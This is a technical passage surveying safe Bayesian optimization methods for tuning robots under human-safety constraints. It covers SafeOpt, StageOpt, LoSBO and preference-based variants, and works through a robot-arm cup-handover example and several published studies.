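StageOpt's safety theorem assumes nothing about the reward. It assumes that the seed is safe, the margin never changes faster than L, the sensor noise is no worse than stated, and the margin function is no larger or more irregular than the bound B allows. The width β of the confidence intervals comes from the formula in the previous section, with B, R and γ all describing the constraint.

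If the assumptions hold, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 1 − δ. The theorem also shows that, after a finite number of trials, the certified set will contain everything the robot could reach from the seed if it knew each margin to within a tolerance ε.

The tolerance can matter a good deal. Suppose the true margin in the speed example is 53 − 60v newtons at speed v metres per second. The arm is then safe up to about 0.88 metres per second. With a tolerance of 5 newtons, the theorem guarantees expansion only up to 0.8, because the margin is less than 5 newtons at higher speeds. The person who wants 0.9 will never get it, because the peak force there would be 51 newtons, which is over the limit.

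A smaller tolerance would bring the guaranteed edge closer to 0.88, but halving the tolerance at least quadruples the theorem's bound on the number of trials. The bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable settings. Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 possible settings, so the bound is too large to help plan an afternoon of trials.

The formula for β has become more usable. In the previous section's example, it gave about 6.2 standard deviations. With the same invented numbers, the 2015 SafeOpt formula would give about 570 after 20 trials. With intervals that wide, the arm would almost never leave its seed. Most robotics researchers skip the formula and set β to 2 or 3, which, as Stenger and colleagues note, often invalidates the guarantee.

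Berkenkamp and colleagues found the Lipschitz constant hard to choose, since too high a value makes the robot too cautious and too low a value can let unsafe trials through. On the quadrotor, they dropped the constant and certified a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound was high enough. They proved that this version is still safe if the confidence intervals are valid, but not that it eventually explores every setting within reach.

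StageOpt's optimality theorem is about the reward, which has its own B, R and γ. If the reward function is regular enough and the noise is limited, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot will have tried a setting whose reward is within a chosen distance of the best in the certified set after enough trials.

Sui and colleagues proved this theorem for numerical rewards and the upper-bound rule, not for comparisons. The proof also shows only that some trial was nearly the best, not which one. A robot with numerical scores can use them to make a reasonable guess, but a robot with only comparisons has to rely on its reward model again. So when people only compare handovers, StageOpt's trials are proven to be safe, but not to lead to a good handover.

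### One patient and 564 trials

Sui and colleagues tested the comparison version of StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia, paralysis that affects all four limbs, who was trying to regain the ability to grip. The algorithm chose patterns of electrical stimulation for a device with 32 electrodes on the patient's spinal cord. A poor pattern could cause pain or set back the patient's rehabilitation.

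The patient completed 564 trials over 10 weeks. The paper reports that StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one patient. The 564 trials were not independent, because each pattern depended on earlier results from the same body. If they had been independent, the absence of violations would suggest a violation rate below about 0.5% per trial. StageOpt's guarantee also applies to a whole course of trials, and this was one course. A method that caused a violation in half of all patients would have an even chance of passing this test. It would take 59 patients without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of courses are safe.

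Some of the patient's safety also came from outside StageOpt. The algorithm chose which electrodes to use, while the researchers searched exhaustively through a narrow range of stimulation frequencies and strengths. Sui and colleagues do not say which measurement, or whose judgment, determined that a pattern was unsafe. If it was the patient's report of discomfort, the safety constraint depended on the person, unlike one based on a force reading.

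The improvement over the physicians is harder to interpret. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. The authors acknowledge that this rules out recovery over the 10 weeks, but recovery was the purpose of the therapy. If the patient's grip improved with practice, later patterns would look better than earlier ones whatever the algorithm did. A fairer test would have repeated the physicians' best pattern near the end, in random order with StageOpt's.

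The study does show that a person can complete hundreds of trials chosen by such an algorithm without reported harm. Few people would sit through 400 handovers before a robot got good at passing them a cup, but an arm with three settings should need far fewer trials than a device with 32 electrodes.

### How many comparisons does the search need?

More recent theory helps with the missing optimality proof. Researchers measure a search by its *regret*, which adds up how much worse the robot's choices were than the best available one. When a person compares two handovers, the regret is how far above 50% their chance of preferring the best handover to each one is, averaged over the two. If they would prefer the best handover to one 70% of the time and to the other 60% of the time, the regret is the average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15.

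Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that the total regret of their algorithm after T comparisons grows no faster than

√(Γ(T)·T)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the most information that T comparisons could provide about the reward, much like γ in the formula for β. For many common kernels Γ(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero.

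Earlier bounds were Γ(T)·κ²·√T and (Γ(T)·T)^(3/4). For rougher reward functions, both can grow as fast as T or faster, which makes them useless as guarantees. The factor κ reflects how little the robot learns when one handover is much better than the other, since the answer is nearly certain in advance. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, and the first bound includes its square. Kayal and colleagues removed κ from the growth rate by discarding poor settings in rounds, so that later comparisons involve handovers of similar quality.

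Surprisingly, comparisons need the same order of trials as numerical scores, even though each answer is a single bit. The constants could be large, however, and the bound applies only once T is big enough, so it is mainly useful for showing how the number of comparisons grows as the target gets stricter.

Suppose, as an invented starting point, that 30 comparisons are enough to find a handover that loses to the best one 60% of the time. Reducing that to 55% would halve the gap from an even split. In theory, this takes about four times as many comparisons, or 120, if the reward function is very smooth. For a rougher reward function that depends on three settings (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5), it takes about nine times as many, or roughly 275. If each comparison needs two new handovers at half a minute each, the person will spend more than four and a half hours on them.

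These figures describe how a worst-case guarantee grows, so a real session may go better. The exoskeleton and handover studies got useful results from 12 to 30 rounds when tuning a few settings over narrow ranges. But I would not expect the theory to make up for ten poorly chosen settings on a robot.

 

Kayal and colleagues' algorithm has no safety constraint, but it could run in StageOpt's second stage, where the certified set can stay fixed. Their theorem would then provide the optimality guarantee that StageOpt lacks for comparisons, while the safety theorem would still apply to the force. They tested the algorithm on artificial functions and restaurant ratings. It divides a budget of 100 comparisons into rounds of 10, 32 and 57, with one left over, and within a round it picks pairs without regard to the answers so far. This might frustrate a person in front of a robot, who could reject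 the same kind of handover several times before the arm stopped offering it.

### Getting more from each handover

One way to reduce the number of physical trials is to have the person compare each handover with the previous one. This gives 100 answers from 101 handovers, whereas using a new pair for each comparison would take 200. The person also has to remember only the last handover. However, a method that chooses its pairs this way has one of the two weaker regret bounds above.

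The person can also start comparing trials during stage one. StageOpt's comparison version already collects these comparisons, so the trials that expand the safe set also improve the reward model. However, the comparisons don't affect which expander the robot tries next.

Perhaps people's comparisons should also guide where the safe set expands. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the set in every direction, even towards settings already known to be worse than others. StageOpt's first stage has the same weakness. If the person clearly dislikes a stiff arm, there is little point in using ten trials to find out exactly how stiff it can safely be. The paper's alternative expands the set only where the best setting might still lie. A version for comparisons would have to be careful about ruling out directions based on a few noisy answers, but a mistake would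 only make the handover worse, without putting the person at risk, as long as every trial came from the certified set.

Data from one situation can also help in another. Berkenkamp and colleagues add a *context* to the model, meaning a condition the algorithm doesn't control, such as the quadrotor's flying speed. For the arm, the context might be how full the cup is or who is receiving it. The robot can then use trials with earlier people to certify some settings for a new person. If it can't certify any, it can stop and ask an engineer for a safe starting point. This saves trials only to the extent that the model treats people as alike. If the next person pulls much harder than the model allows, the arm may certify a handover that is unsafe for them.

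## Why can safe Bayesian optimization still fail on hardware?

SafeOpt and StageOpt keep every trial safe only if the force behaves as the engineer assumed. On a real arm, the engineer can rarely check that assumption before the first handover.

In the speed example, the engineer assumed that the force margin falls by at most 100 newtons for each extra metre per second. SafeOpt started from a margin of 40 newtons at 0.2 metres per second, so it certified every speed up to 0.6. If the margin can actually fall by 250 newtons per metre per second, it may drop by 100 newtons between 0.2 and 0.6, to −60. The first handover at 0.6 metres per second could then press on the person with 110 newtons, although the limit is 50. With the correct bound, SafeOpt would have certified speeds only up to 0.36 metres per second.

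This mistake is easy to make. In an idealized collision, the peak force is v·√(m·k), where v is the speed, m is the moving mass and k is the stiffness of the contact. With a mass of 4 kilograms and a soft contact of 2,500 newtons per metre, the slope of peak force against speed is 100. If the gripper hits a bony wrist instead of a soft palm and the contact is about six times stiffer, the slope is about 250.

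### What the proof takes for granted

The safety theorem's other assumptions can fail too.

The algorithm assumes that the seed is safe and does not check it. If engineers measured their gentle handover on a colleague who takes cups calmly, it may not be safe for someone who snatches. The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors become rare at least as fast as in a bell curve of known width. A person who yanks the cup once in fifty handovers produces errors far larger than engineers would expect from the other forty-nine.

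The kernel includes a length scale, the distance between settings over which the force is assumed to stay similar. If it is too long, a few readings shrink the error bars around settings that the arm has never tried.

The bound on complexity is B in the formula for β. Each kernel defines a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and assigns each function in it a size, the RKHS norm. The norm grows with the function's height and with how sharply it varies. Take a kernel with a standard deviation of 10 newtons and a correlation of ρ = 0.98 between two neighbouring stiffness settings. A force function that is 10 newtons above average at both settings can have a norm of about 1, but one that is 10 newtons above average at one setting and 10 below at the other must have a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)) = 10.

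Measurements can therefore give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because a sharper wiggle may lie between the settings tried so far. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a usable upper bound.

### What engineers use instead

Fixing β at 2 or 3 avoids the need for B but gives up the proof. Stenger and colleagues accept that such a guess may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also point to a 2019 study of an autonomous race car that reported safety violations caused by the wrong kernel settings in the Gaussian process. Many later researchers kept those settings fixed during learning, but it isn't always clear how to choose them for a function that nobody has measured. Refitting them as data arrive can be dangerous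 too. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier applications in which refitting led to violations.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt tries something unsafe when β, or the norm used to calculate it, is a guess. They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run and the correct kernel and slope limit. With β fixed at 2, SafeOpt tried something unsafe in about 4% of runs on average, and in 29% of runs on the worst function. They then calculated β from theory, but assumed a norm of 2.5 instead of the true 10. The average fell to 0.9%, but the worst function still had violations in 13% of runs.

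An engineer can't rely on the average violation rate, even though it looks acceptable against the second test's 1% target, because they have one arm with one force function and can't tell in advance whether it is one of the bad ones. The theory works if someone supplies the correct norm, and with it there were no violations in a million runs.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise limit

The remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. After a trial at setting x with a measured margin y, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

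y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant, as before. The proof is short. The true margin at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′. If L and E are correct, and the seed is safe, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified setting to try next, so engineers can change β or refit the kernel mid-session without affecting safety. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons could also guide this choice without affecting safety.

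In the artificial tests, LoSBO had no violations and found better settings than SafeOpt did when given the correct norm. However, Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real arm. They also have no proof that LoSBO eventually explores everything within reach, and they suspect that in some unusual cases it doesn't.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulation. The collision formula is one way to do this, but its result depends on the stiffness value the engineer enters. Trials can also show that L is too low. In the speed example, if the margin falls steeply from the start, a trial at 0.3 metres per second would show a loss of 25 newtons where the assumed L allowed 10. An arm that raises its speed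 in small steps could stop there. Trials can't prove that L is high enough, because the margin may fall more steeply at speeds not yet tried.

Choosing E is harder when a person is holding the other side of the cup. Suppose their pull changes the peak force by up to 8 newtons either way, and the arm measures a margin of 25 newtons at 0.5 metres per second. With L = 100 and E = 8, LoSBO certifies speeds up to 0.67 metres per second. The typical force at that speed is within the limit, but a hard pull could still raise the actual force to 8 newtons over it. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent false alarms from noisy readings near the limit. In a handover, the extra force is not just noise in the readings, so doubling E protects the person. With E = 16, LoSBO certifies speeds only up to 0.59 metres per second.

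Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints and tested it on a real Opel Astra that steered itself around a track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated sideways disturbance. The algorithm tuned one steering setting over 15 trials and then three settings over 13. The car never violated either constraint, and the performance measure improved by 70% in the first experiment and about 28% in the second.

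The values of L came from expert knowledge and simulation. During the tests, a communication fault also caused the algorithm to receive some wrong measurements. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to them, but the proof doesn't cover errors larger than E. If any were off by more than E, the car's safety depended on the other assumptions being more cautious than necessary.

### Three ways to assume less, or something else

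Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumptions about the constraint function. Their algorithm uses online conformal prediction to adjust its error bars according to how reliable they have been so far, so it becomes more cautious after an unsafe trial. In return, the engineer must accept some unsafe trials. If the measurements are exact, the share of unsafe trials stays below a chosen rate, which can be small but not zero. If they are noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires a known limit on how often large errors occur.

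At a violation rate of 5%, a session of 40 handovers may include two violations. The guarantee limits how often violations occur but not how large they are, so with a limit of 50 newtons, the peak force in those two handovers could be 51 newtons or 150. This may be reasonable when a violation only wastes a sample, but not when it could injure someone's hand. The abstract describes tests on synthetic and real-world data and does not mention a robot.

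*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) keeps the norm bound but allows noise that depends on the setting and often produces large errors. This suits a handover, because a stiffer arm may pass on more of a person's tug. The algorithm draws random errors from a noise model and uses the largest as its noise bound. For a single measured function, the paper's settings require 71 draws before the first trial and 128 by the twentieth.

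Their theorem guarantees safety with 90% probability, at 99.9% confidence in the random draws. But the noise bound may fail in up to 10% of trials, and the proof doesn't appear to account for how those chances add up over a session, so the guarantee for a whole session looks weaker than the theorem suggests. The method also needs a noise model to draw from, which for the cup-handing arm would have to include how people grab. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a Franka arm over 200 trials without a violation, but only in simulation.

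*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. The engineer specifies how to generate random functions that the real one might resemble. The algorithm draws many of them, adjusts each to fit the readings so far, and uses the highest and lowest values at every setting as its bounds. In one example with 1,000 settings, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions. Only 41 of them touched the bounds, and a method that accounts for this needed 674 for its final bounds.

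The recipe can include sudden jumps in force, which no finite Lipschitz constant allows. Such a jump might occur if the gripper releases late and the cup's handle catches on a finger. However, the proof assumes that the real force function is another random draw from the same recipe. If the engineer never thought of the handle and left the jump out of the recipe, the bounds may be wrong.

This method was tested on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod upright. It tuned two settings over 20 trials without a violation. However, the guarantee was 90% for each trial, which over 20 independent trials would leave only a 12% chance of no violations. To guarantee 95% for the whole session, the engineer would have to limit the risk to 0.25% per trial, which requires more random functions and usually gives wider bounds.

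### Too cautious to learn

An engineer who doesn't know the norm could choose a very high value. In tests by Fiedler and colleagues, this kept the trials safe but often prevented any learning. Even with the correct norm of 10, SafeOpt failed to start exploring in 30% of runs. With an assumed norm of 20, this rose to 68%. A person working with such an arm might receive the same gentle handover twenty times.

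Even with correct bounds, an arm can't reach safe regions disconnected from the seed, such as high speeds beyond a band of dangerous vibration. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by monitoring the robot during a trial and intervening if necessary.

GoSafe first explores around the seed, as SafeOpt does. It then starts the robot from different positions and speeds to find the states from which a known controller can keep it safe. After this, it can try settings it has not certified. If the robot nears a state from which recovery is no longer certain, GoSafe switches to a backup controller it has already found to work there. If a trial ends without an intervention, GoSafe adds the new setting to the safe set and can continue the search from it.

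Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum. After 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials, GoSafe used 100 more to learn where it could recover, and then searched for new regions. It interrupted most of the trials in that search, but found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The rod never fell. A standard method that tolerates violations found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe's proof still depends on the norm bound, and the experiment used a fixed β of 3.

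GoSafe would be hard to use for handovers. The robot can't start a person's hand at a hundred positions and speeds, and it would learn little from an interrupted handover about whether the person would have liked the complete one. It would also have very little time to intervene. In the idealized collision above, the force peaks about 63 milliseconds after contact with the soft palm and 25 milliseconds after contact with the stiff wrist. At the 50 measurements per second used for the pendulum, the arm would get about three readings before the peak for the palm and only one for the wrist. The backup controller would have to act before contact, which means predicting where the person's hand will be.

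## Can people's judgments alone mark out which trials are unsafe?

Every safety constraint so far has needed a sensor measurement. No sensor on the arm can measure whether a handover felt rough or frightened someone, so the robot has to rely on what the person reports to limit those harms. It already collects comparisons, but no number of comparisons alone can show that a handover is unsafe.

Suppose a handover counts as unsafe when its reward is below zero. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person will prefer the second of two handovers 73% of the time whether their rewards are −1 and 0 or 4 and 5, although the first handover is unsafe only in the first case. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so the person's answers can't show which case is true. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) requires the rewards to add up to zero,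 which is harmless when the aim is to find the best few options. But if a robot judged safety this way, it would classify some handovers as unsafe whenever the rewards differed, even if the person enjoyed all of them.

A Gaussian process can hide the problem, because it gives every setting an estimated reward and an error bar even when all its data are comparisons. The overall level of those estimates comes from the model's starting assumption, usually that rewards average zero, so applying SafeOpt's rule to them would make its safety judgments depend on that assumption. For example, two handovers might have rewards that are independent under the starting assumption, each with a standard deviation of 1. If unlimited comparisons showed that the rewards differ by exactly 1, the estimates would be −0.5 and 0.5, but the standard deviation of the two rewards' average would still be 0.71, the same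 as before the first comparison.

The level can also differ between situations. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, collected preferences from nine healthy adults under different walking speeds, loads and levels of fatigue. Participants compared settings only within one condition, and Baek et al. note that such comparisons do not directly determine how the level differs between conditions. For the arm, the best way to hand over a full cup might be worse than the worst way to hand over an empty one, and the comparisons within each situation could be the same whether or not this is true.

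Baek and colleagues also asked people to label each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable. But their model uses the labels only to create more comparisons, in which an acceptable setting beats an unacceptable one, so it loses the information about how acceptable each setting is in absolute terms. The comparisons are enough to find a preferred setting, which was their aim, but would not be enough to decide whether a setting is acceptable at all.

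### Putting a threshold on the scale

The robot needs a fixed point to measure rewards from. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a comparison between an item and a threshold. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which is about language models, lets people reject every answer offered and gives that choice a reward of zero. The arm could ask the person whether they would rather have picked up the cup from the table themselves.

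One fixed point is enough to recover the rewards if the robot knows how noisy the person's answers are. If it doesn't, one point is not enough, because doubling both the rewards and the noise also leaves every prediction of those answers unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in its model, two kinds of label on single items are enough to recover both the rewards and the noise.

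ROIAL, the algorithm that maps an exoskeleton user's reward across all gaits, combines labels with comparisons. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, gave users four labels: "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good". Three thresholds on the reward scale, b₁, b₂ and b₃, separate them. The probability that a gait with reward r gets the lowest label is

P(very bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁ − r)/c))

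where c is the amount of noise in the labels. With b₁ = 0 and c = 1, a reward of −1 gets this label 73% of the time and a reward of 4 about 2% of the time. Labels can therefore separate the two cases that comparisons could not.

Before each trial, ROIAL draws a random subset of gaits and keeps those for which

μ(x) + λ·σ(x) > b₁

ROIAL picks the one of these gaits whose label and comparison should be most informative about the reward. If the engineer sets λ to a positive value, uncertainty counts in a gait's favour, and ROIAL keeps the gait until there is fairly good evidence against it. If λ is negative, uncertainty counts against the gait, as in SafeOpt.

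Suppose the arm uses this rule with b₁ = 0, and an untried handover has an estimated reward of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With λ = 0.45, the left side is 0.07, so the arm can try the handover even though its model gives a 63% chance that the true reward is below the threshold. Setting λ = 0.45 allows settings with up to a 67% chance of being very bad, and λ = −0.45 allows up to 33%. An engineer who wanted that chance below 2.3% for each setting would need λ = −2, and the arm would then need a safe seed to start from.

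Li and colleagues used λ = 0.45 with people. They argue that safe exploration methods treat unsafe actions as catastrophic, which makes them too conservative when an occasional bad gait is tolerable. In their simulations, however, the more cautious λ = −0.45 led to fewer bad gaits and predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as well as no restriction did. Using it with people might have made the users' reward maps only slightly less accurate.

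Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits in the Atalante exoskeleton. The gaits varied in step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched, which gave 1,750 combinations. ROIAL learned from each user's first 30 trials and predicted their labels for the last 10. The users did not know when the test began. Most predictions were within one category of the user's label. All three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

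Predicting a gait's rating to within one category is a weak test of safety, because "bad" and "very bad" are neighbouring categories. Li and colleagues described a "bad" gait as one that the user dislikes but that does not feel unsafe, so an error of one category could confuse a gait that feels unsafe with one that the user merely dislikes. They also excluded from the test any gait that ROIAL predicted would be very bad. This was considerate to the users, but it means the study can't show how often ROIAL wrongly rejected a gait.

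The lowest label also covers gaits that feel unsafe and gaits so uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat them. The risk of falling is different from both, and the engineers dealt with it separately by computing stable gaits in advance. Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, a later algorithm related to ROIAL, uses people's feedback to tune a safety filter.

### How far one "safe" label reaches

SafeOpt can grow its certified set because a force reading shows how much margin is left, which a label of "safe" doesn't. Suppose an engineer knows that force rises in a straight line with speed, and the arm measures 5, 7.5 and 10 newtons at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. The line reaches the limit of 25 newtons at 1 metre per second, so the engineer can predict the highest safe speed without testing speeds near it. If the person had only called those three handovers safe, the engineer would know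 that the highest safe speed is at least 0.4 metres per second, but not how much higher it could be.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows that yes-or-no labels can support a strict safety guarantee. Its algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and discards any that contradict a label. It takes an action only if every remaining rule classifies the action as safe. To learn more, it looks for situations where the rules disagree, and between runs a person labels the possible actions in those situations.

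SABRE is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action during training if three assumptions hold: the labels contain no errors, the true rule is among the candidates, and the robot knows at least one safe way to behave. In a small artificial problem, it made no unsafe choices in 7,000 runs and needed labels for about 0.2% of the situations and actions it met.

The method works because the person labels actions that the robot has not taken. Someone who sees a picture from a cleaning robot at the top of a staircase can say that it shouldn't drive forward. People find it much harder to say whether a stiffness setting will hurt before they have felt it. If the person can only judge a handover afterwards, yes-or-no labels give the arm no safe way to expand its set of safe settings, because the first trial outside the labelled range could hurt the person.

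Labels with several grades help somewhat. If someone calls a handover "good", its reward is probably well above the threshold for "very bad". An engineer who knew how quickly the reward could fall as the settings changed could then certify nearby settings as safe, as SafeOpt does with force. The collision formula gives at least a rough estimate of how quickly force changes, but nothing similar exists for comfort.

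A robot could also combine the person's reports with a sensor. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, tuned a jumping four-legged robot without knowing the limit on its constraint in advance. Their model estimated the limit using measurements from successful trials and, for the other trials, only the fact that they had failed. A cup-handing arm could estimate the force that a particular person finds too rough in the same way, while keeping the engineer's 25 newtons as the maximum. Marco and colleagues intended their method for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the robot has to have some failures in order to find the limit.

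### Learning from crashes

Several methods allow some failed trials but try to reduce their number. *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) asks the user to compare trials and to say whether each one was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The algorithm uses these labels to estimate the probability that an untried setting will be acceptable. It penalizes settings where that probability is low, but it can still try one that looks promising enough to outweigh the penalty.

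C-GLISp estimates how likely a setting is to be feasible by taking a weighted average of the labels so far, counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Until the first failure, every label is 1, so the average is 1 everywhere and C-GLISp treats even the most extreme setting as certain to be feasible.

CrashPBO, the algorithm in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, uses the reports without a separate model of what is acceptable. After each pair of trials, the user says which was better and whether either was a "crash", which means any outcome that the user rejects. The algorithm then adds *virtual comparisons*, which are answers that nobody gave but that follow from the reports:

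1. If a trial crashed, it loses a virtual comparison to every trial that did not.
2. If a trial did not crash, it wins a virtual comparison against every trial that did.
3. If neither trial in the pair crashed, the algorithm also records the user's real answer.

Ten acceptable handovers and three crashes would produce 30 virtual comparisons. These comparisons lower the estimated reward around the crashes, so the algorithm is less likely to choose settings there. The algorithm needs at least one acceptable trial in the first pair, because otherwise it has nothing to compare a crash with.

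All of CrashPBO's data are comparisons, so adding a constant to every reward still leaves the data unchanged. The model can learn that three handovers were worse than ten others, but it has no threshold that an untried handover must pass. The method learns that a region is bad when the robot crashes there, and the paper states that the method does not guarantee safety.

It does reduce the number of crashes. The authors tested it on artificial functions where about half of all settings would crash. The table gives the average number of crashes per experiment for CrashPBO and for EUBO, the same search without crash reports:

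| What the user compares | EUBO | CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|
| Each new trial with the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Each new trial with the last one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Two new trials | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In the first row, crashes fall by 63%, and the settings that CrashPBO finds are slightly better. Comparing each handover with the previous one, which saves trials and gives the person less to remember, leads to the most crashes. Even at the best rate of 0.11, a session of 40 handovers would include four or five that the person rejects.

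The study also tested SafeOpt, which received numerical scores instead of comparisons. With the correct kernel, SafeOpt had few crashes but explored so little that the settings it found were no better than those from random search. On standard test functions, where its kernel settings and slope limit were guesses, it had slightly more crashes than CrashPBO. Crash reports are still not a substitute for a sensor, because CrashPBO would continue to have crashes under any version of its assumptions.

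The team then tried CrashPBO on three robots. On a small quadcopter, three people each tuned the timing of a backflip over 15 trials and had two or three crashes. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Crashed trials took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the others, so fewer crashes also saved time.

The second robot was a pendulum that had to swing itself upright. CrashPBO failed to get it upright in 4 of 20 trials, EUBO in 8 and random search in 9. With a 5-gram weight attached, CrashPBO failed 6 times, EUBO 8 and random search 12. Each method had only one run in each condition. If CrashPBO and EUBO were equally likely to fail, a gap as large as 4 against 8 in CrashPBO's favour would still occur about 15% of the time.

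The third robot balances on a single wheel while a person steers it. The user rejected 4 of 20 trials on a figure-eight course because the robot was unstable, and 3 of 20 on a ramp because it turned too slowly.

The rejections on the ramp point to a danger for handovers. CrashPBO treats a trial that was too slow the same as one that was out of control. An impatient person might report the arm's gentlest handovers as crashes, and the algorithm would move away from settings that engineers know are safe. If the arm has to learn about danger from these reports, it should ask people separately whether a handover was unpleasant and whether it was frightening or painful.

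### A trusted baseline

Instead of asking for labels, the robot can measure new behaviours against one that people already trust. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* gives each option a score, which is the probability that it would beat the best available option. The best option scores 0.5 against itself, and all others score 0.5 or less. The constraint adds up the score of the better option in each pair and requires

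total for the pairs shown ≥ (1 − α) × total for the baseline

after every round. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.1, the better option in each pair must score at least 0.36 on average.

An older method called CLUCB does something similar for numerical rewards. Before trying anything new, it computes the lowest total reward consistent with its data and checks that this is high enough. The paper proves that this test can fail badly when the data are comparisons. In its example, every reward is at least 0.5, and every pair the learner could show is acceptable. But the comparisons fit equally well if every reward is 0.5 lower. With α = 0.1, the test requires an average of at least 0.45 per round, and under the lower rewards the learner can guarantee no more than 0.225. The learner therefore returns to the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs.

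This happens even if the learner knows the baseline's exact rewards, because the old test does not use them to correct the level. According to the paper, a test based on differences from the baseline would avoid the problem.

The paper's own algorithms work with differences throughout. If the rewards of a pair are on average no more than c below the best, the better of the two must score at least 0.5 − c/4. The algorithm keeps a safety budget that starts at zero. With a baseline score of 0.4 and α = 0.1, a new pair with c = 1 changes the budget by 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. If that would make the budget negative, the algorithm instead shows the baseline with another option, which adds 0.04. Three such rounds add 0.12, which is enough to allow the new pair.

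Comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result, so the algorithm pairs the baseline with another option that might still be the best and should be informative to compare. This lets it keep learning while it rebuilds the budget.

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every round and the algorithm needs only a finite number of these fallback rounds. One algorithm assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and another handles more general rewards. The learner needs a limit on how far the baseline can be from the best, but not the baseline's exact score.

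In simulations with α = 0.05, an ordinary algorithm's running total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 39% higher. Both algorithms were tuned beyond what the theory covers, so the proof does not apply to those runs.

The main difficulty for a robot is that the constraint counts only the better option in each pair. Someone who sees two film recommendations can ignore the worse one, but a person comparing handovers has to experience both. If the arm pairs its trusted handover with one that spills hot coffee, the pair still scores 0.4. Fallback rounds are no safer, because the second option is there to provide information, and early in learning the algorithm may not have ruled out the dangerous ones. The paper leaves open a version in which every pair must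 meet the standard, but a robot would need every handover to meet it.

The score also measures preference. If someone likes fast handovers, a fast and dangerous one can beat the baseline and easily satisfy the constraint. The method does not recover the missing level either. If every available handover hurt, the least painful would still score 0.5. The baseline is useful for safety because an engineer tested it, and a person's preference for another handover does not show that the other one is safe.

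### Missed and inconsistent labels

People also overlook unsafe events. For *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers labelled 240 videos of simulated robots as safe or unsafe. An automatic checker flagged 98.8% of the cases that reviewers called unsafe, and reviewers agreed with 95.8% of its alarms. *SafeStage* still does not treat the human labels as a perfect record, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video. Some of the alarms that reviewers rejected may have been real.

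Someone taking a cup from a robot can feel contact that a person watching a video would miss, but may not report it. Suppose a person reports only half of the handovers that are too rough. After 20 handovers with the same settings and no complaint, the rate of overly rough handovers could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. If the person reported every overly rough handover, the upper limit would be 14%.

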